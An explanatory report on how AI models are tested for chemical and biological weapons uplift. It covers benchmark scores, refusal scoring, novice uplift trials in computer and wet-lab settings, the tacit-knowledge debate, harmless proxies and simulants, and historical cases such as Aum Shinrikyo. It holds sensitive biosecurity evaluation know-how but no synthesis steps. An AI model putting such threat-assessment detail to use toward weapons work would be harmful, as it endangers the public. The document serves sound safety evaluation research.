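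The best remedy is to test a version of the model without safety training, which developers call *helpful-only*, and to measure refusals separately. *BioTIER* (2026) measures only refusals, by recording which biological topics a model will discuss. Outside evaluators often have no access to a helpful-only version, in which case they should publish the score with refusals counted both ways.

### Where the models stand

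OpenAI's system card for Astra reports four tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | Threshold and who set it | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54%, from 19 scientists | 41% | 45% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36%, from 12 scientists | 48% | 63% |
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio) | 31%, from 36 virologists | 56% | 63% |
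| Tacit knowledge | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63% | 90% |

The thresholds are not equally demanding. The 80 percent threshold for tacit knowledge comes from taking the most common expert answer to each question, and a group that pools its answers this way usually beats most of its members. The other three thresholds come from individual scientists. Astra fell short only on ProtocolQA, which is odd because OpenAI calls the errors in that test "egregious", and this is a reason to check the marking before treating the result as reassuring.

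OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, though it says laboratory trials might change that conclusion. It is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test, which it regards as saturated. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.1 can also give novices such help, so its tests now measure whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains.

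OpenAI's tests for that higher level ask models to predict the results of real experiments. Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the results, and the laboratory has already supplied the right answers. The experiments are fairly safe. One involves viruses that infect only bacteria, and another uses virus particles that cannot reproduce.

Astra missed the threshold on all four tests, and a helpful-only version missed it on the three for which OpenAI reports that version's score. On predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. But no expert took these tests. OpenAI set the thresholds mainly through internal discussion and a survey of outside specialists, and it calls them preliminary. The low scores are evidence that Astra cannot yet do this kind of prediction well.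 They are weaker evidence that it couldn't help design a new pathogen, because nobody has shown how well a model would have to predict to do that.

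## Checking biology tests in the laboratory

By mid-2025, the leading models outscored most virologists on written questions about failed experiments. Researchers can test whether that knowledge helps a novice by running an uplift trial on a harmless task.

Two studies published in February 2026 used much the same models and got very different results. In one, participants worked at a computer, and the models helped them a great deal. In the other, participants worked in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle cells, microbes or chemicals, and the models made no clear difference to how many of them finished the work.

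### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran the computer study for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers. The study used ten tasks from eight sets of tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with access to models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could consult several and compare the answers.

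Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) of novices without them. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87. Although the headline result is stated as 4.16 times as accurate, adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times.

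Four of the tests had an expert baseline, and novices with models beat it on three. On the VCT, novices with models averaged 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices without models and 22 percent for virologists. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 33 percent and novices with models scored 25 percent.

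Models working alone scored 49 percent on that molecular biology test, nearly twice as much as novices using models. Novices often failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise a good answer. When people with models said they were completely confident, they scored only about 45 percent. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in a quiz because they can waste a week of work.

On one long virology task, the model group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53 percent against 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, and they suspect that this left participants with a paper to read instead of a difficult search. If so, much of the models' value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

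Scale AI says that it kept the study digital to limit potential harm, and that participants would still have had to apply any knowledge in the real world.

### Novices in a laboratory

Luca Righetti was a senior author of the other study, which is close to the trial he had proposed. The research group Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

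Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type that doesn't cause disease. Together, these three tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

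| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| All three | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the model group and 63 percent of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference.

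Most participants never finished, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far they got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group had got that far. The exception was the final step of the cloning task. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

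The researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is most consistent with a modest benefit, but the interval runs from a moderate handicap to more than double the chance of success. The estimate deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

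### What nine finishers can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the pooled estimate by coincidence.) So the trial is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

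The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They sized the trial by assuming that 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. With a true success rate of 6.6 percent in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17 percent.

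The result is less consistent with an effect as large as the one in the computer study. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, about 23 percent of the model group, or 17 or 18 people, should have finished, but four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The data support about that much, but not the stronger claim that models made no difference. The trial could easily have missed a rise from 6.6 to 12 percent, which would mean nearly 60 more successes among a thousand people attempting the same work.

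The trial showed that a model can score above experts on a written test without bringing novices close to expert results in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices in the trial could use o3 every day for eight weeks.

Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although models can comment on pictures of an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More practice with AI might have improved the results, but people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

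The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain restricted materials, and the researchers simplified the cloning. They also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use their own product from one stage in the next. But participants could not ask anyone for advice or study the subject at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

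### Wrong advice before the experiment began

A popular explanation for the trial's result was that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the hands-on skill to follow it. The original data on the cloning task seemed to support this. In the model group, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. Choosing the pieces is a purely computational step that someone can do before entering the laboratory.

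| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21 percent), compared with 12 of 29 (41 percent) on the new count. More than half of the people who requested materials ended up with a plan that could not have worked, regardless of their laboratory skill.

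The bad plans often came from the models, which frequently gave wrong advice and poorly handled the vague or incomplete questions that novices tend to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning. That is 32 percent of the model group, compared with the 18 percent of the internet group who succeeded.

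This projection is probably too optimistic. People who chose the wrong DNA may also have been less careful at the bench, and according to the reanalysis, some of them might have failed anyway. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 did not succeed. People also had to produce the virus, and only 14 in the model group did. Better cloning advice could not have raised completion of the core sequence above 18 percent unless it also left people more time for the other tasks.

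The reanalysis therefore weakens the view that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but it doesn't show that skill didn't matter. The results for growing cells also weaken that view. More than half of the internet group managed this task alone, although it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor.

In the reanalysis, many of the failures came from wrong advice on points that newer models get right. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 model would give novices little help. It would be stronger evidence if poor manual technique had caused nearly all the failures, because a better model would then have made little difference.

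### The argument over tacit knowledge

The case that tacit knowledge is decisive rests largely on the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, made it in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and records of several state and terrorist programmes. She argues that even well-funded programmes rarely got the results they expected. Living organisms are sensitive and unpredictable, and experienced people and teams often could not pass on what they knew about handling them. Secrecy made this harder by restricting contact between people who needed to learn from each other.

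SecureBio published a reply in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They start from three established kinds of tacit knowledge:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the steady hand needed to measure tiny volumes.
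- *Communal* tacit knowledge is spread across a team whose members know different parts of the work.

They judge each skill's importance for security by how long it takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it. The table compares their estimates with what a written test can measure.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues | What a written test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Almost nothing |
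| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Whether a model can plan the work, but not whether a person can do it |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Much of it, once someone has described or photographed the failure |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years | Some of the reasoning |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Some of the reasoning, if the test uses unpublished records |

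Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year, as evidence that basic skills are within reach. But most of these people have teachers, equipment and classmates, so the numbers are weak evidence of how fast someone would learn alone and in secret. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point. Over its 39 sessions, which add up to about four full working weeks, most participants learned to grow cells, and few completed anything harder. This fits fairly well with SecureBio's estimate that carrying out a whole procedure takes weeks to months. A determined person with a year to spare might therefore do much better than the trial's participants.

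The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole programmes, which had to develop weapons as well as grow organisms, and much of what she describes is communal knowledge. The trial tested people working alone, so it did not measure team cohesion. SecureBio is concerned with producing a pathogen, and claims that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, the struggles of ambitious state programmes are a poor guide to what a less ambitious attacker could do. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because defending it fully would mean describing the path.

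The historical cases could not show how models change access to weak tacit knowledge. This knowledge is hard to get when only a few specialists have it, but a model that has learned it can pass it on to anyone who asks. Written tests measure it better than other kinds of tacit knowledge, so a high score on a good troubleshooting test still deserves attention.

Expert judgment is also becoming easier to test at a computer. For *LabBench* (a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what the scientists should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, though a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. An expert could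 supply such a hint, but a novice would not know what to say. The scores may be slightly too low, because the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided and another choice might have been just as good.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Most earlier tests used charts and images selected for publication, but everyday laboratory work often produces ambiguous images and conflicting results. Using raw data brings a written test closer to the skill of recognising a failure, although someone still has to carry out the experiment and collect the data.

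### Is a harmless virus easier to work with?

A laboratory trial can use real cells and real equipment, but the organism is still a proxy. Hong and colleagues do not say whether their virus is easier or harder to work with than one that could cause a pandemic, and there are reasons to suspect either.

Adeno-associated viruses are common research tools, so researchers have published plenty of advice about them and suppliers sell the necessary materials. Participants received some of the materials ready-made, and a mistake would not have made them ill. Someone working with a dangerous virus would have to obtain restricted materials and avoid infecting themselves. But a harmless virus can require more careful technique than a dangerous one.

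After the trial, but before finding out who had been in which group, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark, the amount of virus required for success, to a fifth of the original figure because the small quantities of DNA they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. The change was fair to the participants, but the pass mark therefore reflects what was feasible in that laboratory rather than what an attacker would need.

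The organism's difficulty cancels out between the two groups only if the model helps as much with a pathogen as with the organism they both used. A shortage of published advice about a pathogen would hold back both the internet group and the model, so the uplift could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by repeating the trial with several harmless organisms, some well documented and others obscure, some easy to handle and others difficult. If the uplift were similar for all of them, researchers could more reasonably assume similar uplift for a dangerous organism. If it varied widely, they could infer little about other organisms from a result with just one.

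At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the internet group, but its breakdown adds up to two. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and experts had helped anyone who got stuck.

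The pilot's most useful product is a list of five criteria for a laboratory proxy, in order of importance:

1. It should be safe, even if a participant makes any plausible mistake.
2. It should be hard enough that few or none of the people without AI can finish it.
3. It should represent work that a particular kind of attacker would do, with equipment that attacker might have.
4. It should come in separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next.
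5. Its results should depend on measurements and not on an observer's opinion.

The Active Site trial shows a problem with the second criterion. A task that nearly everyone fails without AI can reveal a large benefit, but if nearly everyone also fails it with AI, it cannot reveal a modest one. The Los Alamos task was too easy to separate the groups well, and Active Site's core sequence was too hard. Dividing a task into separate segments helps. Active Site's partial-progress results were informative because people who failed at cloning could still show what they could do with cells.

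Equipment usually gets too little thought. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. A written test of the same procedure would probably have missed this fault.

### AISI's studies and newer models

AISI has run its own laboratory studies but has published few details. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives one figure from a writing task, in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is close to the 4.16 in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, so models helped a great deal in both studies of written work.

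AISI scored plans on a ten-point scale and had a selection of AI-generated plans carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale was sound. This is a good way to check the scoring, and more test writers should do it. It shows that some of the plans could work, but not that the novices who wrote plans could have carried them out. The laboratory work is easy to misread in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which reports the figure and adds that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory.

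Transformer also quotes AISI as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. That may well be true, but five people in Active Site's internet group completed a hard sequence without a model. To support a claim about uplift, AISI would need to publish how many people succeeded with and without one.

The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND shows that models from 2026 give better advice, but it does not show what novices would do with that advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work that could find greater uplift. A developer who cites the 2025 trial to show that a current model gives novices little help is therefore relying on results from much weaker models.

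Laboratory trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, which METR puts at $2.9 million, but more than the VCT, at an estimated $0.4 million. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. It also notes that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place.

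METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the written tests that developers run on each new model. Over time, this would show which test scores correspond to real success in the laboratory. The plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, so an open-weight model would have to be tried before its release.

### When machines do the handling

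So far, people have had to do the physical work for models, but automated laboratories could reduce that dependence. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built one called AutoDNA, in which AI agents plan a molecular biology experiment from an ordinary written request and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, without living cells or animals. They did not test whether novices could do dangerous work with the system.

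If robotic laboratories become common, computer-based tests will reflect the threat more closely. Manual skill matters less when a robot measures the liquid, so the outcome would depend more on a model's ability to choose the right materials and plan the work. The 4.16 from the computer study might then be a better guide than the 0.79 from the Active Site trial, at least for the steps that a machine can carry out. The person would still need access to the laboratory, which its operators could refuse.

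AutoDNA first simulates each set of instrument instructions, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the machine, but a dangerous experiment with no such mistakes would pass. Turner therefore wants evaluators to test the whole system, including whether it recognises and blocks prohibited requests. To do this safely, they could add a third group to a trial like Active Site's and give that group access to both a model and an automated laboratory. They could also have separate testers submit harmless requests that the screening is supposed to stop.

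## Choosing proxies for chemical weapons work

A harmless test seems able to come closer to the threat in chemistry than in biology, though not as close as in cyber. A chemist who makes a medicine or a pesticide uses much the same techniques as one who makes a poison. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for better insecticides, and many insecticides still belong to the same broad family of compounds. Textbooks document most of the general methods. Instruments can identify a product and measure its purity, so a harmless synthesis can be graded objectively, much as a computer break-in can.

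Harmless tasks become poorer proxies as the work gets closer to a weapon. Governments control the agents and many of their starting materials under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so few chemists have carried out the most relevant syntheses, and no public evaluator can set one as a task. Harmless tasks also lack the danger of making a nerve agent, where a minor spill could kill the person doing the work.

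Success in a small flask is weak evidence that someone could make a large batch, because a larger vessel loses heat less easily. A vessel ten times as large in every dimension holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface through which to lose heat.

| Part of the work | Harmless stand-in | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a synthesis | Planning one for a medicine | Restricted methods, and suppliers who refuse to sell |
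| Working at the bench | Making a harmless compound | Mortal danger to the person doing it |
| Checking the product | Analysing a harmless product | Little, if the attacker has similar instruments |
| Making a large quantity | Scaling up a harmless reaction | Storing and containing a lethal product |
| Spreading it | Defence research with harmless substitutes | Some of the agent's physical and chemical behaviour |

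For planning and checking, harmless chemical proxies fall between cyber and biological ones in how closely they match the real task. For production in quantity, they may be worse than biological proxies, because a harmless virus multiplies in much the same way as a dangerous one.

### The tests in use

Most published chemistry tests of AI models don't take advantage of this closeness. The most common is the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 multiple-choice questions on general chemistry, synthesis and chemicals with both peaceful and harmful uses.

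| Model | WMDP chemistry | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 86.3% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 71% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | 83.2% |
| Code World Model | 64.6% | 78.1% |

The score for Nova 2.0 Lite comes from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Meta's report on its coding model. All five models score 10 to 17 points lower in chemistry. They may know less chemistry, or the chemistry questions may just be harder. An expert baseline would help settle which, but neither report gives one.

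Krishna and colleagues also used a test with pictures of 105 chemical structures, which experts had classed as dangerous, safe or contested. The model had to recognise each chemical, judge its hazard, and then either answer a question about it or refuse. This is a reasonable test of a finished product, but a poor way to show that a model lacks an ability, because it combines knowledge and caution in one score. A model could do badly by misreading the picture, refusing a safe question or answering a dangerous one, and only misreading the picture suggests that it lacks the ability.

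The best public example of a chemistry test comes from AISI, which has separate sets of more than 280 open-ended questions for chemistry and for biology. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. By late 2025 the best models scored about 60 percent above the experts in biology, and AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up".

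Some of that gap may be due to the experts. A model that scores 60 percent above the biology baseline has an absolute score of about 61 percent. The same score in chemistry would be only 27 percent above the baseline, because the chemists did better on their questions than the biologists did on theirs. A reader who sees only the relative figures could wrongly conclude that the model is weaker in chemistry.

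AISI also has chemistry questions about experiments that go wrong, on which experts score 38 percent. These questions are a closer proxy for practical help than WMDP is, but they are private, and the published results cover only models released up to October 2025.

### One verdict for two fields

Developers often assess chemical and biological weapons together, using mostly biological tests. In the "Chemical & Biological Evaluation" section of its report, Meta sets out to measure "two key capability domains in biology". Ten of the eleven tests listed are biological, and the other is the chemistry part of WMDP. Meta concludes that releasing the model is unlikely to add to catastrophic chemical or biological risk.

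The WMDP result somewhat supports this conclusion, since the coding model had the lowest chemistry score of the four open models Meta compared. But it is almost no evidence that the model can't help someone make a chemical weapon.

The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows a similar imbalance, with about one page on chemical risk followed by about nine on biology, including two uplift trials. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached a single judgment on chemical and biological weapons, and the next sentence of its summary is about biological safeguards.

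AISI uses separate question sets for chemistry and biology but combines the two fields elsewhere. One of its summary charts shows progress on writing "chemistry & biology" protocols, while in its detailed account AISI calls the same tasks "dual-use biology procedures". AISI also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but doesn't name the field.

Evidence from biology alone is enough to conclude that a model *can* help with chemical or biological weapons, and merging the two fields then errs on the side of caution as long as the safeguards cover both. Merging can do harm when a developer concludes that a model *cannot* help with either, because that conclusion needs evidence from both fields. Suppose biology tests make a developer 98 percent sure that a model lacks the biological ability, but thin chemistry tests leave the developer only 70 percent sure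 that it lacks the chemical one. If the two judgments are independent, the developer can be only about 69 percent sure that the model lacks both abilities. More biology tests could raise that figure to 70 percent at most.

Strong performance in biology doesn't show how capable a model is in chemistry either. A model trained heavily on protein and DNA data could be excellent at designing genes and mediocre at planning a chemical synthesis, or the other way round.

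Some reports assess chemical and biological weapons separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, on an open model from the American company Reflection AI, gives each its own rating. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also reports chemistry separately, which makes a gap easy to see. The laboratory tested troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge in biology, but only hazardous knowledge in chemistry.

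McCaslin and colleagues treat "ChemBio" as one field in their reporting standard, but they ask developers to explain which threat each test is relevant to. A developer who followed that rule strictly would have to label each test as chemical, biological or both, and readers could then count the chemical tests.

### An uplift trial on paper

No public trial appears to have compared novices working in a chemistry laboratory with and without a model, as Active Site did in biology. Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran the closest equivalent, a trial of written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies with human participants, of which nine were wholly or mainly about biology and one mixed several fields.

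Their own trial covered all four kinds of weapon, with 137 people in the chemical part. Participants had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in either. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, and wrote a plan covering everything from getting materials to avoiding detection.

One group of 45 people used a pre-release model from the start. Another 92 had only the internet for a six-hour session, and 45 of them returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. This let the researchers measure the model's uplift both in writing a plan and in improving one. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime marked each plan without knowing who had used the model.

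The model gave no measurable technical uplift in chemistry. When people revised plans, it improved some operational parts, such as planning and evasion. This did not meet the study's threshold for *material* uplift, which required a statistically significant rise of at least a tenth of the scale on the same measure for both new and revised plans.

Under this rule, even a large relative increase in a small probability may not count as material. Technical experts gave chemical plans written from scratch with the model an average 12 percent chance of delivering the weapon. The difference from the internet group had to be at least 10 percentage points to count as material, so a fivefold increase from 2.4 to 12 percent would have fallen just short. The study could have missed an increase that large on the measure closest to a successful attack, though the ratings of separate stages may have had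 more room to rise.

Experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of chemical cases, compared with 19 percent of biological ones. The model taught chemistry well by the experts' standards, but the technical plans did not measurably improve. Public sources may already cover so much chemistry that the internet group could get about as far. If so, the documentation that makes chemistry easy to test also leaves a model less to add. Six hours may also have been too short for people to use what they learned.

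The study also checked whether the plans were reliable enough to be worrying by comparing the experts' estimates with historical rates. The chemical plans passed this check for mass casualties, with an estimated 11 percent chance against a historical rate of 3 percent. This can't show that the model made the plans more dangerous, because the check included only plans written or revised with its help. The result may also reflect how the experts made their estimates more than how dangerous the plans were. They gave the same 11 percent chance to delivering the weapon at all, which implies that nearly every delivered attack would cause at least 100 casualties, whereas only about one in twenty did in the historical data.

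Krishna and colleagues describe a Nemesys study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. It too put chemistry below the threshold and found uplift only in the radiological domain. The two papers may well describe the same exercise, so a developer shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

### What defence researchers learned from simulants

Researchers who test gas masks or study how a nerve agent spreads through soil had to choose proxies long before AI evaluators did. They often use *simulants*, safer compounds that behave like a chemical agent in some respects. They can state how closely a simulant matches the agent because they can measure properties such as evaporation rate.

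*A Review of Chemical Warfare Agent Simulants for the Study of Environmental Behavior* (Bartelt-Hunt, Knappe and Barlaz, 2008) compares the properties of the main agents with those of possible substitutes. An ideal simulant would match an agent in every relevant way except toxicity, but no compound does, so the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone studying how fast an agent evaporates needs a simulant with similar volatility. In a study of how the agent breaks down in water, the way the simulant reacts matters much more than its volatility.

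In a common test of protective suits, volunteers wear the suit in a chamber filled with the vapour of methyl salicylate, the main ingredient of oil of wintergreen, while pads on their skin collect whatever gets through. The compound resembles mustard agent closely enough to reveal leaks around the seams, mask and gloves. It doesn't blister skin, but it also doesn't react with materials as mustard does, so the test can't show how long the fabric would survive contact with the real agent. Licensed laboratories can check that by exposing small pieces of the fabric to the agent.

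An AI evaluator can follow the same approach by first deciding which part of the threat to test, then choosing a proxy that matches the features that matter for that part. WMDP matches some of the subject knowledge. A test in which people make a harmless compound would match much of the bench technique, but not the fear of handling a dangerous one. Averaging the two scores would make no sense because they measure different things, as a simulant's volatility and its rate of breakdown do.

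The rule that a proxy should be no harder than the real task also applies to chemical simulants. Keeping out a simulant suggests that a suit will also keep out the real agent only if the simulant penetrates the suit at least as easily as the agent would.

A proxy that more closely matches a chemical weapon can also be more dangerous. Some of the compounds most similar to nerve agents are themselves toxic or under trade controls. Test writers face the same trade-off when they make a question more realistic by basing it more closely on a real weapon.

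Defence researchers finish by running a small number of tests on the real agent to check the simulant, a step AI evaluators mostly lack. A government laboratory licensed to handle chemical agents could have its chemists judge a model's advice against restricted knowledge, without publishing the questions. This would be only a partial check, because nobody would observe a novice following the advice.

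### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a rare example of a group that tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it released botulinum toxin and anthrax several times, with no known casualties. Its chemists then made the nerve agent sarin. The cult's sarin attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thousands more needed treatment after the subway attack.

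Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied the cult for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, partly by interviewing former members in prison. In *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, they judge the biological programme a failure and the chemical one more capable than the subway attack suggested. They conclude that chemical weapons are probably more accessible to such groups than biological ones. But the chemical programme was only a partial success, because the cult's plant for mass-producing sarin never worked as planned, accidents were frequent, and members struggled to spread the agent effectively.

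The comparison is valuable because the cult's chemical and biological programmes shared the same leaders, money and secrecy. But the leading chemist had graduate training in organic chemistry, while the head of the biological work had studied viruses and was trying to produce bacteria and toxins. *Molecular Investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo Anthrax Release in Kameido, Japan* (Keim et al., 2001) found that the anthrax matched a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. With a different strain or biologist, the comparison might have turned out differently.

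The case proves that a well-funded group outside any government can make a nerve agent and kill people with it. It also suggests that evaluators should treat producing an agent in quantity and spreading it as separate obstacles. It doesn't show how often such groups succeed or how much a model would help them. If chemistry is the easier field without AI, a model may help less there, although the danger is greater to begin with.

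Gupta and colleagues give broader historical figures, from a database of plots by groups and individuals outside government.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
| Plots in which the attacker used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| Plots with 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

Chemical plotters were about twice as likely as biological plotters to go on to use an agent, which fits the lesson that Danzig and colleagues drew from Aum. The difference in casualties is less convincing. About 5 percent of the chemical attacks that went ahead caused 100 or more casualties. If biological attacks had the same rate, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that none of the 23 would cause that many. The chemical plots also needn't have involved anything as difficult as sarin, since an attacker can use a common industrial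 poison. A test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent therefore leaves out some of the easier ways to cause harm.

### What a chemistry test should include

A developer who wants to claim that a model can't help with chemical weapons needs to assess its chemistry ability separately. The most useful addition to WMDP would be open-ended questions about failed experiments on harmless compounds, with an expert baseline, as AISI has. Some questions should give the model raw instrument readings instead of an expert's description of the fault.

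The largest gap is the lack of a laboratory trial. Novices with and without a model's help could try to make an ordinary painkiller or another harmless compound under supervision, and an instrument would measure the amount and purity of what they produced. Purity readings are quick and hard to dispute, so scoring would be easier than in the biology trials. As in biology, the trial should use several harmless substitutes. Some participants could also try to repeat their success at a somewhat larger scale.

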